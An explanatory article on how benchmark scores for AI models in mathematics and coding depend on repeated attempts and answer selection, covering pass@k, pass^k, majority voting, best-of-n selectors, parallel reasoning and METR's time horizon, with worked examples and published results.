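# How repeated attempts and answer selection affect AI scores in mathematics and coding

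## What counts as one attempt, and what do pass@k, majority voting and best-of-n measure?

Researchers test AI language models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with answers that an evaluator can check. The usual score is the share that a model gets right. A model can answer the same question a hundred times at modest cost, so the score depends on how evaluators treat repeated attempts. Some grade one answer per question. Others grade the most common answer or one that another program picks, and some count the question as solved if any of the hundred answers is right. Published results in mathematics and programming include all of these methods, often distinguished only by a short label.

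The number of attempts allowed per problem can double a model's score. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex-S, a code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 short programming problems. It solved 37.7% of them with one attempt per problem, and 77.5% when it had a hundred attempts per problem and only one had to be right.

An attempt, which researchers also call a "sample", is one complete run of a model on a task, ending in one answer or one finished piece of work. Steps within the run don't count as separate attempts. A model makes one attempt even if it tries an algebraic approach, drops it and starts again from a diagram before answering. The same is true of a coding agent that goes through six rounds of running its program, reading the error message and fixing the bug before it submits its work. The definition is less clear for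 parallel reasoning, where a system runs several lines of reasoning at once and merges them into one answer. The user sees a single attempt, but the system may have used something like a vote to produce it.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software uses those probabilities to choose one. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes how the temperature setting affects this choice. When the temperature is above zero, the software draws a token at random, weighted by the probabilities. At zero, it always takes the most likely token, so the output should be the same on every run.

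In practice, a model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. That small difference can change which token ranks highest. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation mainly to server load, because the number of requests a server handles together changes the order of the additions, and users can't control that number. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the type or number of processors also changed the output at temperature zero.

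A single different token can change the rest of a run, because every later token depends on the ones before it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents and found that two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

This makes single scores on a short test very noisy. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports repeated runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, on AIME 2024, a set of 30 American competition mathematics questions. Single runs scored from 60% to 80%, or 18 to 24 questions right, and the running average settled at about 71%. Scores on longer benchmarks vary less, but still too much for a single run to confirm the small gains that many papers report. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times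 on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 repairs to real software projects. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not narrow the spread.

### pass@1: one attempt

Because a model can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on another, the natural score for a single attempt is its chance of success, averaged over the questions. This score is called pass@1, mean pass rate or avg@N. A good estimate averages several runs of every question, even though the name pass@1 suggests a single run. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, averaged 80 runs per question to get a reference ranking of 20 reasoning models on four mathematics contests.

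Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat pass@1 as a central measure of practical performance, because a user wants the task done without having to ask again. They also warn that more runs make the score more precise only for the questions tested. Estimating more precisely how the model would do on other questions of the same kind requires more questions. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, treating all 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, when the correct figure was 7.3.

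### pass@k: at least one success in k attempts

For pass@k, also called coverage, the evaluator makes k attempts at a question and counts it as solved if at least one is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with chance p and the attempts are independent, all k fail with chance (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nobody knows p exactly, however. The obvious way around this is to make k attempts and see whether any succeeds, but that gives only a yes or a no per question and so a noisy score. Chen and colleagues instead made n attempts, with n larger than k (they used 200 attempts for values of k up to 100), counted the c correct ones and computed

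pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over the questions. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the share of possible groups of k in which every attempt failed.

If a model answers one question ten times and gets three right, 21 of the 45 possible pairs of attempts contain no correct answer, so Chen and colleagues' estimator puts pass@2 at 1 − 21/45, or 0.533. Putting the observed success rate of 0.3 into the first formula would give 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. That shortcut is biased because it lets the same attempt fill both places in a pair, which adds no second chance. Chen and colleagues' estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions of the test. It also yields pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100 from one batch of attempts.

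Coverage rises quickly with the number of attempts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a problem on which 50 of 200 attempts pass, so pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.94. Chen and colleagues printed a very hard sample problem that their model had a 0.5% chance of solving in a single attempt. With a hundred attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 39%.

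The best temperature for pass@k rises with k, because a varied set of attempts is more likely to contain a correct one. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. If an evaluator tunes the temperature separately for each score, the gap between pass@1 and pass@k reflects the change in temperature as well as the extra attempts.

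### Majority voting and best-of-n: many attempts, one submission

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as in effect submitting the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle, a check that already has the criteria for correctness. Nobody has to identify the right attempt. Majority voting and best-of-n instead reduce many attempts to a single submission without an oracle, and the evaluator grades only that submission.

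Majority voting, labelled cons@k or maj@k, submits the most common answer among k samples, even if fewer than half of the samples gave it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it for language models as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 chains of reasoning per question and counted only the final answers. Weighting each vote by the probability that the model had assigned to its own output, adjusted for length, made almost no difference. The method needs no answer key or extra training, but it does require answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Programs and proofs are harder to match because two correct ones are rarely the same word for word.

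Best-of-n draws n samples and submits the one that a selector rates highest. A selector is anything that chooses among samples without seeing the answer key, such as a set of tests the user wrote, a model trained to score solutions, or a language model acting as judge. Best-of-n scores tend to fall between the single-attempt score and the share of problems with at least one correct sample. Codex-S, for example, solved 37.7% of problems in a single attempt and produced at least one correct program among a hundred samples on 77.5%. When Chen and colleagues chose the sample with the highest average token probability, it was correct on 44.5%. A best-of-n score measures the model and its selector together, so it means little without a description of the selector.

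In coding, it is easy to confuse a selector with an oracle because both may consist of tests. If the same tests choose the program and grade it, best-of-n is the same as pass@n.

### pass^k: success every time

A business that lets an agent handle refunds cares more about whether the agent always gets a case right than whether it ever can. For such uses, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service. If each attempt has a known chance p of success, pass^k equals p^k. The unbiased estimate from n attempts with c successes is C(c, k) / C(n, k). With three correct answers in ten attempts, 3 of the 45 possible pairs contain two correct answers, so pass^2 is 0.067, compared with 0.533 for pass@2.

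On the retail tasks in τ-bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The model must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and done poorly on others, a difference that the 61% average doesn't show. Bjarnason and colleagues report a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5% for one of their coding agents.

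*Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a measure that lets the evaluator set what share of k attempts must be correct, with pass@k and pass^k as the two extremes. On the paper's contest-style mathematics benchmark, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview got at least half of 16 attempts right on 74.9% of questions, and all 16 right on 40.1%.

### Four questions under every measure

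An invented test of four questions shows how much the measures can differ for the same model behaviour. On question A, a single attempt has a 0.9 chance of being correct. On B the chance is 0.4, and the wrong answers are scattered, so no single one is common. On C it is 0.3, but one wrong answer has a 0.5 chance of coming up. On D it is 0.02, and one wrong answer is far more common than the right one.

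| Question | pass@1 | pass@64 | Majority vote of 64 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | about 100% | about 100% | 43% |
| B | 40% | about 100% | about 100% | under 0.1% |
| C | 30% | about 100% | about 3% | under 0.01% |
| D | 2% | 73% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Average | 40.5% | about 93% | about 50% | about 11% |

For B, a single attempt is right about half the time, and majority voting over sixty-four samples is almost always right. For C, voting does much worse than a single attempt because the most common answer is usually wrong. The next section covers when voting and selection work and when they fail.

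Best-of-64 has no column because its score depends on the selector. A perfect selector would score 93%, the same as pass@64, and one that chose at random would stay at 40.5%. A selector that recognised the right answers to A, B and C but guessed on D would score about 75%. One that favoured the common wrong answer to C could do worse than choosing at random.

The averages in the last row come from scoring each question separately and then averaging the scores. Averaging first gives different results. Putting the average chance of 40.5% into the formulas would give a pass@64 of practically 100% and a pass^8 of 0.07%, but the true figures are 93% and 11%. Milletarì and Kundu make the same point in general terms. A model's published pass@1 is therefore not enough to calculate its pass@k, which also depends on how the chances are spread across questions.

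An evaluator needs the answer key to grade any of these scores, but the scores differ in whether the key also helps produce the answer. A user without the key gets pass@1 by asking once. The same user could run majority voting by asking 64 times and counting the answers, or best-of-n by adding a selector. The user could not match pass@64, because the 64 answers to question D would usually include a correct one but the user could not tell which it was. The exception is a task with its own reliable check, such as a proof that a computer can verify, where the check can replace the oracle in identifying a correct answer. Pass^k describes how far to trust a model and doesn't give the user a way to get a better answer. Eight matching replies show that the model is consistent, but they can all be wrong, as on question C, where the model fairly consistently makes the same mistake.

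### The 50% time horizon

Another measure has become common for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a command line. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It is the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time, where length means how long a skilled human needs. The agent may finish much sooner.

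METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people from one second to 30 hours. It timed skilled people on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Every agent made about eight attempts at each task, and METR marked each attempt as a success or a failure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of estimates, reports six independent runs per task. METR uses these runs to estimate the chance of success in one run, and an agent gets no extra credit for succeeding once in six. The time horizon is therefore based on pass@1.

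To get from success rates to a horizon, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. With p for the chance of success, h for the horizon and t for the length of the task, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log2 h − log2 t).

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When t equals h, the right side is zero, so the odds are even and p is 50%. The slope β determines how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 on METR's own tasks, which means each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8 (e to the power 0.6). With this slope, the success rate of a model with a two-hour horizon would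 decline gently, from about 65% on one-hour tasks to 50% on two-hour tasks, 35% on four-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks. Where β is below 0.25, so that a doubling multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28, METR considers the link between length and difficulty too weak for a horizon to be very meaningful.

The same slope also determines the horizon at other success rates. At 80% success the odds are four to one, so with β at 0.6 the task has to be about five times shorter than at 50%. This agrees with Kwa and colleagues, who found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR's publications don't all use the same units for the slope, however. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) uses the natural logarithm of task length, and on that scale a slope of 0.6 per doubling becomes about 0.87.

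The curve is a simplification, and failures on easy tasks can distort it. In the 2026 analysis, METR changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes into a success in the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Although this only improved the results, the estimated 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could now fall more steeply.

A 50% chance of success at a given task length can also mean either that the model solves half of such tasks every time or that it solves each of them half the time. METR's results fall between these two cases. On tasks that take people from 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks and failed on every run for another third. Results on the remaining third varied from run to run, so a second attempt could help there. It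 is harder to know whether more attempts would solve any of the tasks the agent always failed, because half a dozen failures in a row are too few to distinguish a zero chance of success from a 2% chance, like the one on question D.

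## When do many samples yield one correct answer?

On question D of the invented test, 64 attempts usually include a correct answer, but majority voting almost never submits it. A system has to produce a correct answer in at least one sample and then pick it out without the answer key. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured these two abilities separately, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 128 problems from MATH, a set of school-level competition problems. With 100 samples per problem, 82.9% of the problems had at least one correct answer, and with 10,000 samples, 98.44% did. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most went from answering 40.50% of the problems correctly to 41.41%.

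### Producing a correct answer

In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured coverage on FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics questions. It ran OpenAI's GPT-5 32 times on each of 290 problems. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so a model gains almost nothing by guessing. The last column of the table shows what coverage would have been if GPT-5 had the same 29% chance of solving each problem.

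| Attempts per problem | GPT-5's coverage | Coverage if every problem had a 29% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 39% | 75% |
| 8 | 43% | 94% |
| 16 | 45% | over 99% |
| 32 | 46% | about 100% |

The gap between the columns shows that GPT-5's results vary far more between problems than between attempts at the same problem. On average, one run solved 85 problems and two runs together solved 101, so a second run solved about 81% of the problems the first had solved but only about 8% of those the first had missed. Each doubling of the number of attempts added less than the one before. Going from one attempt to two added 5.4 percentage points, and going from 16 to 32 added 1.5.

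Epoch AI then drew ten of the unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none. If GPT-5 had a 3% chance of solving one of these problems on each attempt, it would have had about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Its chance per attempt could still be much smaller without being zero. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step solution where the model gets each step right half the time. About one attempt in a thousand then succeeds, and the model needs 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Epoch AI's rough guess was that GPT-5's coverage would level off below 50%, though the data don't rule out very slow growth that never stops.

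Switching to a different system solved more new problems than rerunning the same one. When Epoch AI pooled all its runs of various models, 57% of the problems had at least one correct answer. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the pool with a web search tool, solved 14 problems that nothing else had solved, while the 32 runs of GPT-5 added only one. Later models have also far exceeded these results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest set. So when repeated runs of one model with one set of tools stop solving new problems, that is little evidence of how long the remaining problems will stay unsolved.

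Older results suggested that coverage might keep rising with more samples. Brown and colleagues found that it often grew almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each tenfold increase in samples added a similar amount. Coverage for Pythia-160M, a tiny model, rose from 0.27% of MATH problems with one sample to 57% with 10,000. But none of the Pythia models solved any problems from a set of programming contests, even with 10,000 samples per problem.

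*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why coverage grows so gradually. If each attempt at a problem has a chance p of success, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k rises. The average failure rate over a benchmark shrinks much more slowly, because the hardest problems remain unsolved after the others have been solved. If the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k over that range, which is 1/(k + 1). Coverage is then 50% with one attempt, 90% with nine and 99% with 99. By comparison, a single problem with a 50% chance of success per attempt would remain unsolved after nine attempts only once in 512.

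Their general result is that if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), where p is the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b). The even spread is the case b = 1, where halving the unsolved share takes about twice as many attempts. When b is 0.3, which means many more very hard problems, it takes about ten times as many. If the model has no chance on some of the problems, coverage levels off below 100%. GPT-5's results on FrontierMath look more like this last case, although 32 attempts can't distinguish a chance of zero from one in a thousand.

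Coverage can also overstate how often a model found a real solution, because the usual grader compares only final answers. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) reported a pass@256 of 84.5% on MATH for the 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva, a mathematics model from Google. They inspected problems on which voting had failed and only one of the 256 samples had the right answer, and estimated that about 30% of these correct answers rested on faulty or incomplete reasoning. After removing such cases, they estimated that pass@256 was above 68%.

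Brown and colleagues found less of this on GSM8K, an easier set of school word problems. They read 105 solutions with correct final answers and judged 96 sound. They also found a problem with a wrong answer key. It was the only one in their GSM8K sample for which Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave the key's answer in 10,000 attempts.

### When the most common answer is right

Majority voting works if the model gives the correct answer more often than any other. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) gives an example in which the correct answer has a 35% chance and the most common wrong answer has 10%. Most samples are wrong, but they are spread across different answers, so the correct one can still get the most votes.

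*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) contains a proof that voting converges on the model's most probable answer, right or wrong. Each new sample adds to the lead of the most probable answer over any given rival by the difference between their chances, on average. Luck can hide that difference in a small batch, but the chance that it does so falls exponentially as the batch grows. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) puts a number on this. If the correct answer has chance p and the wrong answers have smaller chances q₁, q₂ and so on, the vote of k samples is right with a chance of at least

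1 − Σ exp(−k(√p − √qⱼ)²),

where the sum runs over the wrong answers. Take p = 0.35, six wrong answers at 0.1 each and one at 0.05. With 64 samples, the formula guarantees that the vote is right at least 95% of the time.

When a wrong answer is the most probable, the same mathematics makes a large vote likely to be wrong. On question C of the invented test, a vote of 64 samples is right only about 3% of the time, and a vote of 400 is right less than once in 25,000. As the number of samples grows, a benchmark's voting score approaches the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is correct, while coverage approaches the share on which the model has any chance of producing a correct answer.

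On MATH, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva model scored 27.6% with one attempt and 43.4% with a majority vote over 256 samples. Its pass@256, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, was 84.5%. So on about 41% of the problems, the samples included the right final answer but the vote chose a different one. Lewkowycz and colleagues also found that voting over 64 samples reached 97% of the accuracy it achieved with many more. Once one answer has a clear lead, further samples are unlikely to change the result. Coverage can keep rising because a single correct sample is enough for a problem to count, even if the vote stays the same.

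The gain from voting also varies widely between models. It was nearly 16 points for this version of Minerva. Ousherovitch and Tewari fine-tuned a Mistral model on MATH in the standard way, and voting over 64 samples raised its score only from 21.9% to 23.9%. Voting helps on questions like B, where the model gives the correct answer more often than any other but single attempts are still often wrong. It helps little on questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

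### Picking out a rare correct answer

A selector can recognise a correct answer that appears only once in a hundred samples, which voting can't do. To do so, it has to reject almost all of the other ninety-nine. Even a low rate of accepting wrong answers limits accuracy, and drawing more samples doesn't raise that limit.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem, and the selector accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 samples, about 500 are correct and the selector accepts them all. It also accepts 5% of the 9,500 wrong samples, which is 475. Only 500 of the 975 accepted answers are correct, or about 51%. In general, if the selector accepts a share f of wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

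p / (p + f(1 − p)).

The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula. Drawing more samples makes the selector more likely to accept an answer, but the accepted answer is no more likely to be correct. In the next table, the system submits one accepted answer, or nothing if the selector rejects every sample.

| Samples drawn | At least one is correct | Selector accepts at least one | Submitted answer is correct |
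|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 64% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 99% | 51% |
| 200 | about 100% | about 100% | 51% |

The ceiling is lowest on the hardest problems. With the same selector, 95% of accepted answers are correct if the model has a 50% chance of solving the problem on each attempt, but only 9% are correct if it has a 0.5% chance. Extra samples also increase coverage most on these hard problems. To make 90% of accepted answers correct at a 5% success rate, the selector could accept no more than about 0.6% of wrong answers. Rejecting some correct answers does less harm because the system can draw more samples to compensate.

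If the selector's mistakes are scattered, the system can get past the ceiling by voting. When answers are numbers, it can choose the most common one among those the selector accepted. The correct answer gets 51% of these votes, so it would easily beat many different wrong answers that split the rest. Voting fails if the selector keeps accepting the same wrong answer, and it is harder to do with programs.

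#### Tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how far repeated sampling can raise accuracy on HumanEval, the 164 short programming problems on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per problem. They accepted the programs that passed the original tests, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check which of those were correct. Weaker models produced more incorrect programs that passed the original tests. For some of them, a program that passed was still less likely to be correct than a single unselected program from GPT-4o, so no number of samples could bring those models up to GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy.

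The researchers also asked how many attempts are worth making if a faulty program does harm. They gave each correct submission a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each faulty one. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, even if computing was free. At that penalty, a submission is worth making only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. The models solve the easy problems within a few attempts, and on the harder ones that remain, a program that passes the tests is more often wrong. The best limit was much higher for some models when the penalty was small, and the researchers don't say what penalty would be realistic. The experiment used models from 2024 or earlier on short exercises, so the limit of five shouldn't carry over to other settings, although the formula for weighing correct submissions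 against faulty ones does.

Tests can be unreliable in other ways. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of repairs to real software, had tests that could pass a program on one run and fail it on another. More attempts give faulty programs more chances to pass by luck. They also checked 122 problems from a dataset of programming contests, and the tests for 35 of them rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

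Users often have no tests, but the model can write some. In *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025), a model wrote tests and ten candidate repairs for each software problem. The system used the tests to vote on the candidates, then asked a model to choose. This closed over half the gap between the single-attempt score and coverage.

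#### Trained scorers

When an answer can't be tested by running it, researchers often use a reward model, a model trained to score solutions, as the selector for best-of-n. A larger batch contains more wrong answers, so the reward model has more chances to give one a very high score by mistake. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves that in the worst case best-of-n can get worse as n grows. In its bound, the expected loss grows with the square root of n times the reward model's typical error, until it reaches a constant. The paper also proves that voting can fail no matter how many samples it uses, even if a perfect reward model weights the votes.

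Their method combines the two. It groups matching answers, discards any group that makes up less than a set share of the samples, and submits the remaining answer with the highest average score. They reason that a reward model is least reliable on unusual answers because it was trained on few examples of them. The researchers drew 500 samples per question from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a 500-question subset of MATH. Best-of-n scored 83.6% and voting scored 86.4%. The combined method scored between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the cut-off.

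The combined method clearly improves on best-of-n, but its best result beats voting by only five questions, and the researchers compared the cut-offs on the same test. Its results with larger numbers of samples are a stronger argument for it. On AIME 2024, best-of-n tended to get worse between 100 and 2,000 samples, while the combined method stayed roughly level. However, the method discards rare correct answers. At the cut-off that scored 87.4%, it discarded any answer that appeared in fewer than eight of the 500 samples.

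#### Models as judges

A model can also check its own samples. One prompt in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) instructs the model to go through the main proof of a solution sentence by sentence, quoting each sentence before commenting on it. The prompt also suggests comparing the step with the same step in another solution.

Judges often do better when they compare two solutions than when they score each one alone. In the tournament described in *V1* (2026), a model compares its own solutions in pairs, then compares the better-scoring ones with each other. On a group of hard problems, this raised accuracy from a pass@1 of 40.2% to 63.9%. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), several judges each compare two candidates on one aspect, and a majority of the judges picks the winner.

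More judging doesn't remove all of the errors. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports experiments in which models chose among 128 of their own candidates, using different ways of scoring and comparing them. Extra checking did not raise accuracy to the level of coverage. Part of a judge's error is random, and repeated checks average it out. The rest is bias, such as a steady preference for a particular wrong solution, and repeating the check gives the same wrong verdict. Voting has the same problem on question C, but with answers instead of judgements. Some bias remained even in Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model from Google, on a benchmark of command-line tasks.

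### How parallel reasoning systems merge samples

Some AI products now combine several samples from a model into one answer before the user sees anything. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) describes the basic design. The system gives the model the same question several times, and the model writes a separate chain of reasoning each time.

The simplest ways to combine the samples are a vote or a scorer, as already described. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) describes another, in which the model receives the question and all the chains of reasoning in a new prompt and writes a final answer. This uses the reasoning as well as the answers, so the model might detect where one chain reveals an error in another. It might also join half of one solution to half of another and get a correct answer that none of the samples contained. Coverage is therefore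 not a strict upper limit on the accuracy of this method, as it is for voting and best-of-n. The disadvantage is that many long chains make a very long prompt, which becomes a bottleneck.

A model can also merge solutions in rounds. In recursive self-aggregation, the model combines solutions into new ones, which then go into the next round. *V1* adds a step to this loop in which the model compares pairs of solutions to decide which to keep, and the combination reached a high contest score sooner than aggregation alone. *Parason* (2026) describes PaCoRe, a system that alternates between exploring in parallel and passing messages between the branches.

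Other systems give each branch one part of the problem. Such a branch isn't a sample in the sense used here, because it never attempts the whole task. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, notes that independent chains can reach contradictory conclusions, which makes them difficult to merge. One remedy it lists is to filter them by consensus, which has the same weakness as voting.

Developers can train a model to generate several samples and merge them into one answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes that a model normally isn't told its samples will be merged, so it may produce many near-copies of one solution. The paper's system, ParaGator, rewards the first stage for pass@k, which encourages variety, and the merging stage for pass@1. Training for variety can lower accuracy when the user wants only one sample. When Ousherovitch and Tewari trained a model to produce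 at least one correct answer in 64 samples, its pass@64 on MATH was 67.6%, compared with 59.8% after standard training, but its pass@1 fell from 15.8% to 13.5%.

A system could instead spend the same effort on one sequence of attempts, each revising the last. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares the two approaches using three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a mathematics contest. Independent samples with a majority vote did better than revision.

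Companies disclose much less about their products. TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (2025) quotes Jack Rae of Google DeepMind describing "parallel chains of thought that can integrate with each other". The system can revise or combine ideas from these chains before answering. OpenAI described GPT-5 Pro as GPT-5 set to use parallel computation while answering. OpenRouter, which resells access to models, lists GPT-6 Astra Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-6 Astra with its reasoning mode set to "pro". None of these descriptions gives the number of chains or the rule for merging them.

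Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of the benchmark's 48 Tier 4 problems in a single attempt. The ordinary GPT-5.4, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, also scored 38% when it was given ten attempts per problem and credited if any of them was correct (pass@10). Very good selection among about ten samples would produce a score like Pro's, but so could longer reasoning in each chain.

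The final answer can still vary between runs after merging. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the same 48 problems, one through the web app and one through Epoch AI's own software. Each run solved six problems, and together they solved eight.

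## How much have repeated attempts raised mathematics and question-answering scores?

OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 averaged 74% on AIME 2024 with one sample per question, 83% with a majority vote of 64 samples, and 93% when a trained scoring model re-ranked 1,000 samples. These scores correspond to about 22, 25 and 28 of the 30 questions.

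The last step changed both the number of samples and the selection rule, so their separate contributions to the extra ten points are unknown. Most of the gain probably came from the scoring model, because Lewkowycz and colleagues had found that voting improves very little beyond 64 samples, and a scoring model can pick out a correct answer even when most samples are wrong.

### Why voting helped o1 on AIME and not on GPQA

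OpenAI also tested its models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The same vote among 64 answers barely raised o1's score on this test.

| Test | Model | One sample | Vote of 64 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 4.1 |
| AIME 2024 | o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 12.1 |
| AIME 2024 | o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 8.9 |
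| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o | 50.6% | 56.1% | 5.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | o1-preview | 73.3% | 78.3% | 5.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | o1 | 77.3% | 78.0% | 0.7 |

The 78.3% for o1-preview, an early version of o1, is probably a mistake. OpenAI's scores by subject for the same vote correspond to correct answers on 14 of 19 biology questions, 56 of 93 in chemistry and 77 of 86 in physics. That makes 147 of 198, or 74.2%, so voting probably added only about one point for o1-preview too.

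OpenAI doesn't explain the difference between the two tests, but the answer format must be part of it. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A slip in the working can lead to almost any of them, so wrong answers rarely match. GPQA questions have four options. If a model has a 35% chance of choosing the right one, the other 65% is split among only three wrong options, and a vote over many attempts picks a wrong answer if the model chooses any one of them more than 35% of the time. Good exam writers make wrong options tempting, which makes this more likely.

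The format can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o gained 5.5 points on the same questions. Unlike GPT-4o, o1 reasons at length before it answers and often corrects its own mistakes, which leaves fewer random errors for a vote to remove. Its remaining errors on GPQA may come mostly from missing or mistaken knowledge, and those would recur from sample to sample. In chemistry, its weakest subject, o1 scored 64.7% with one sample and 65.6% with the vote. These averages are only suggestive, because they would look the same if voting had corrected some answers and made nearly as many others wrong.

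### o3 on ARC-AGI with 6 samples and with 1,024

In December 2024 ARC Prize, a non-profit, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model on its ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 solved 75.7% of 100 private tasks with six samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples. On 400 public tasks, the scores were 82.8% and 91.5%. On both sets, the extra samples roughly halved the share of tasks that o3 failed.

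The private tasks allow a fairly clean comparison because o3 made more attempts in the expensive setting without reasoning for longer on each one. Dividing the total tokens by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both settings. Going from 6 samples to 1,024 takes a little over seven doublings, and the score rose by an average of 1.6 points per doubling.

Gaining those points raised the cost per task from $26 to $4,560, at a price that ARC Prize applied later, or about $38,000 for each additional task solved. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task. The time per task rose much less, from 1.3 minutes to 13.8, presumably because many of the samples ran at the same time.

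ARC Prize published no score for a single sample, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the 75.7% depended on using six samples. It also did not explain how 1,024 samples were reduced to an answer. In its post, ARC Prize guesses that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning with the help of an evaluator model.

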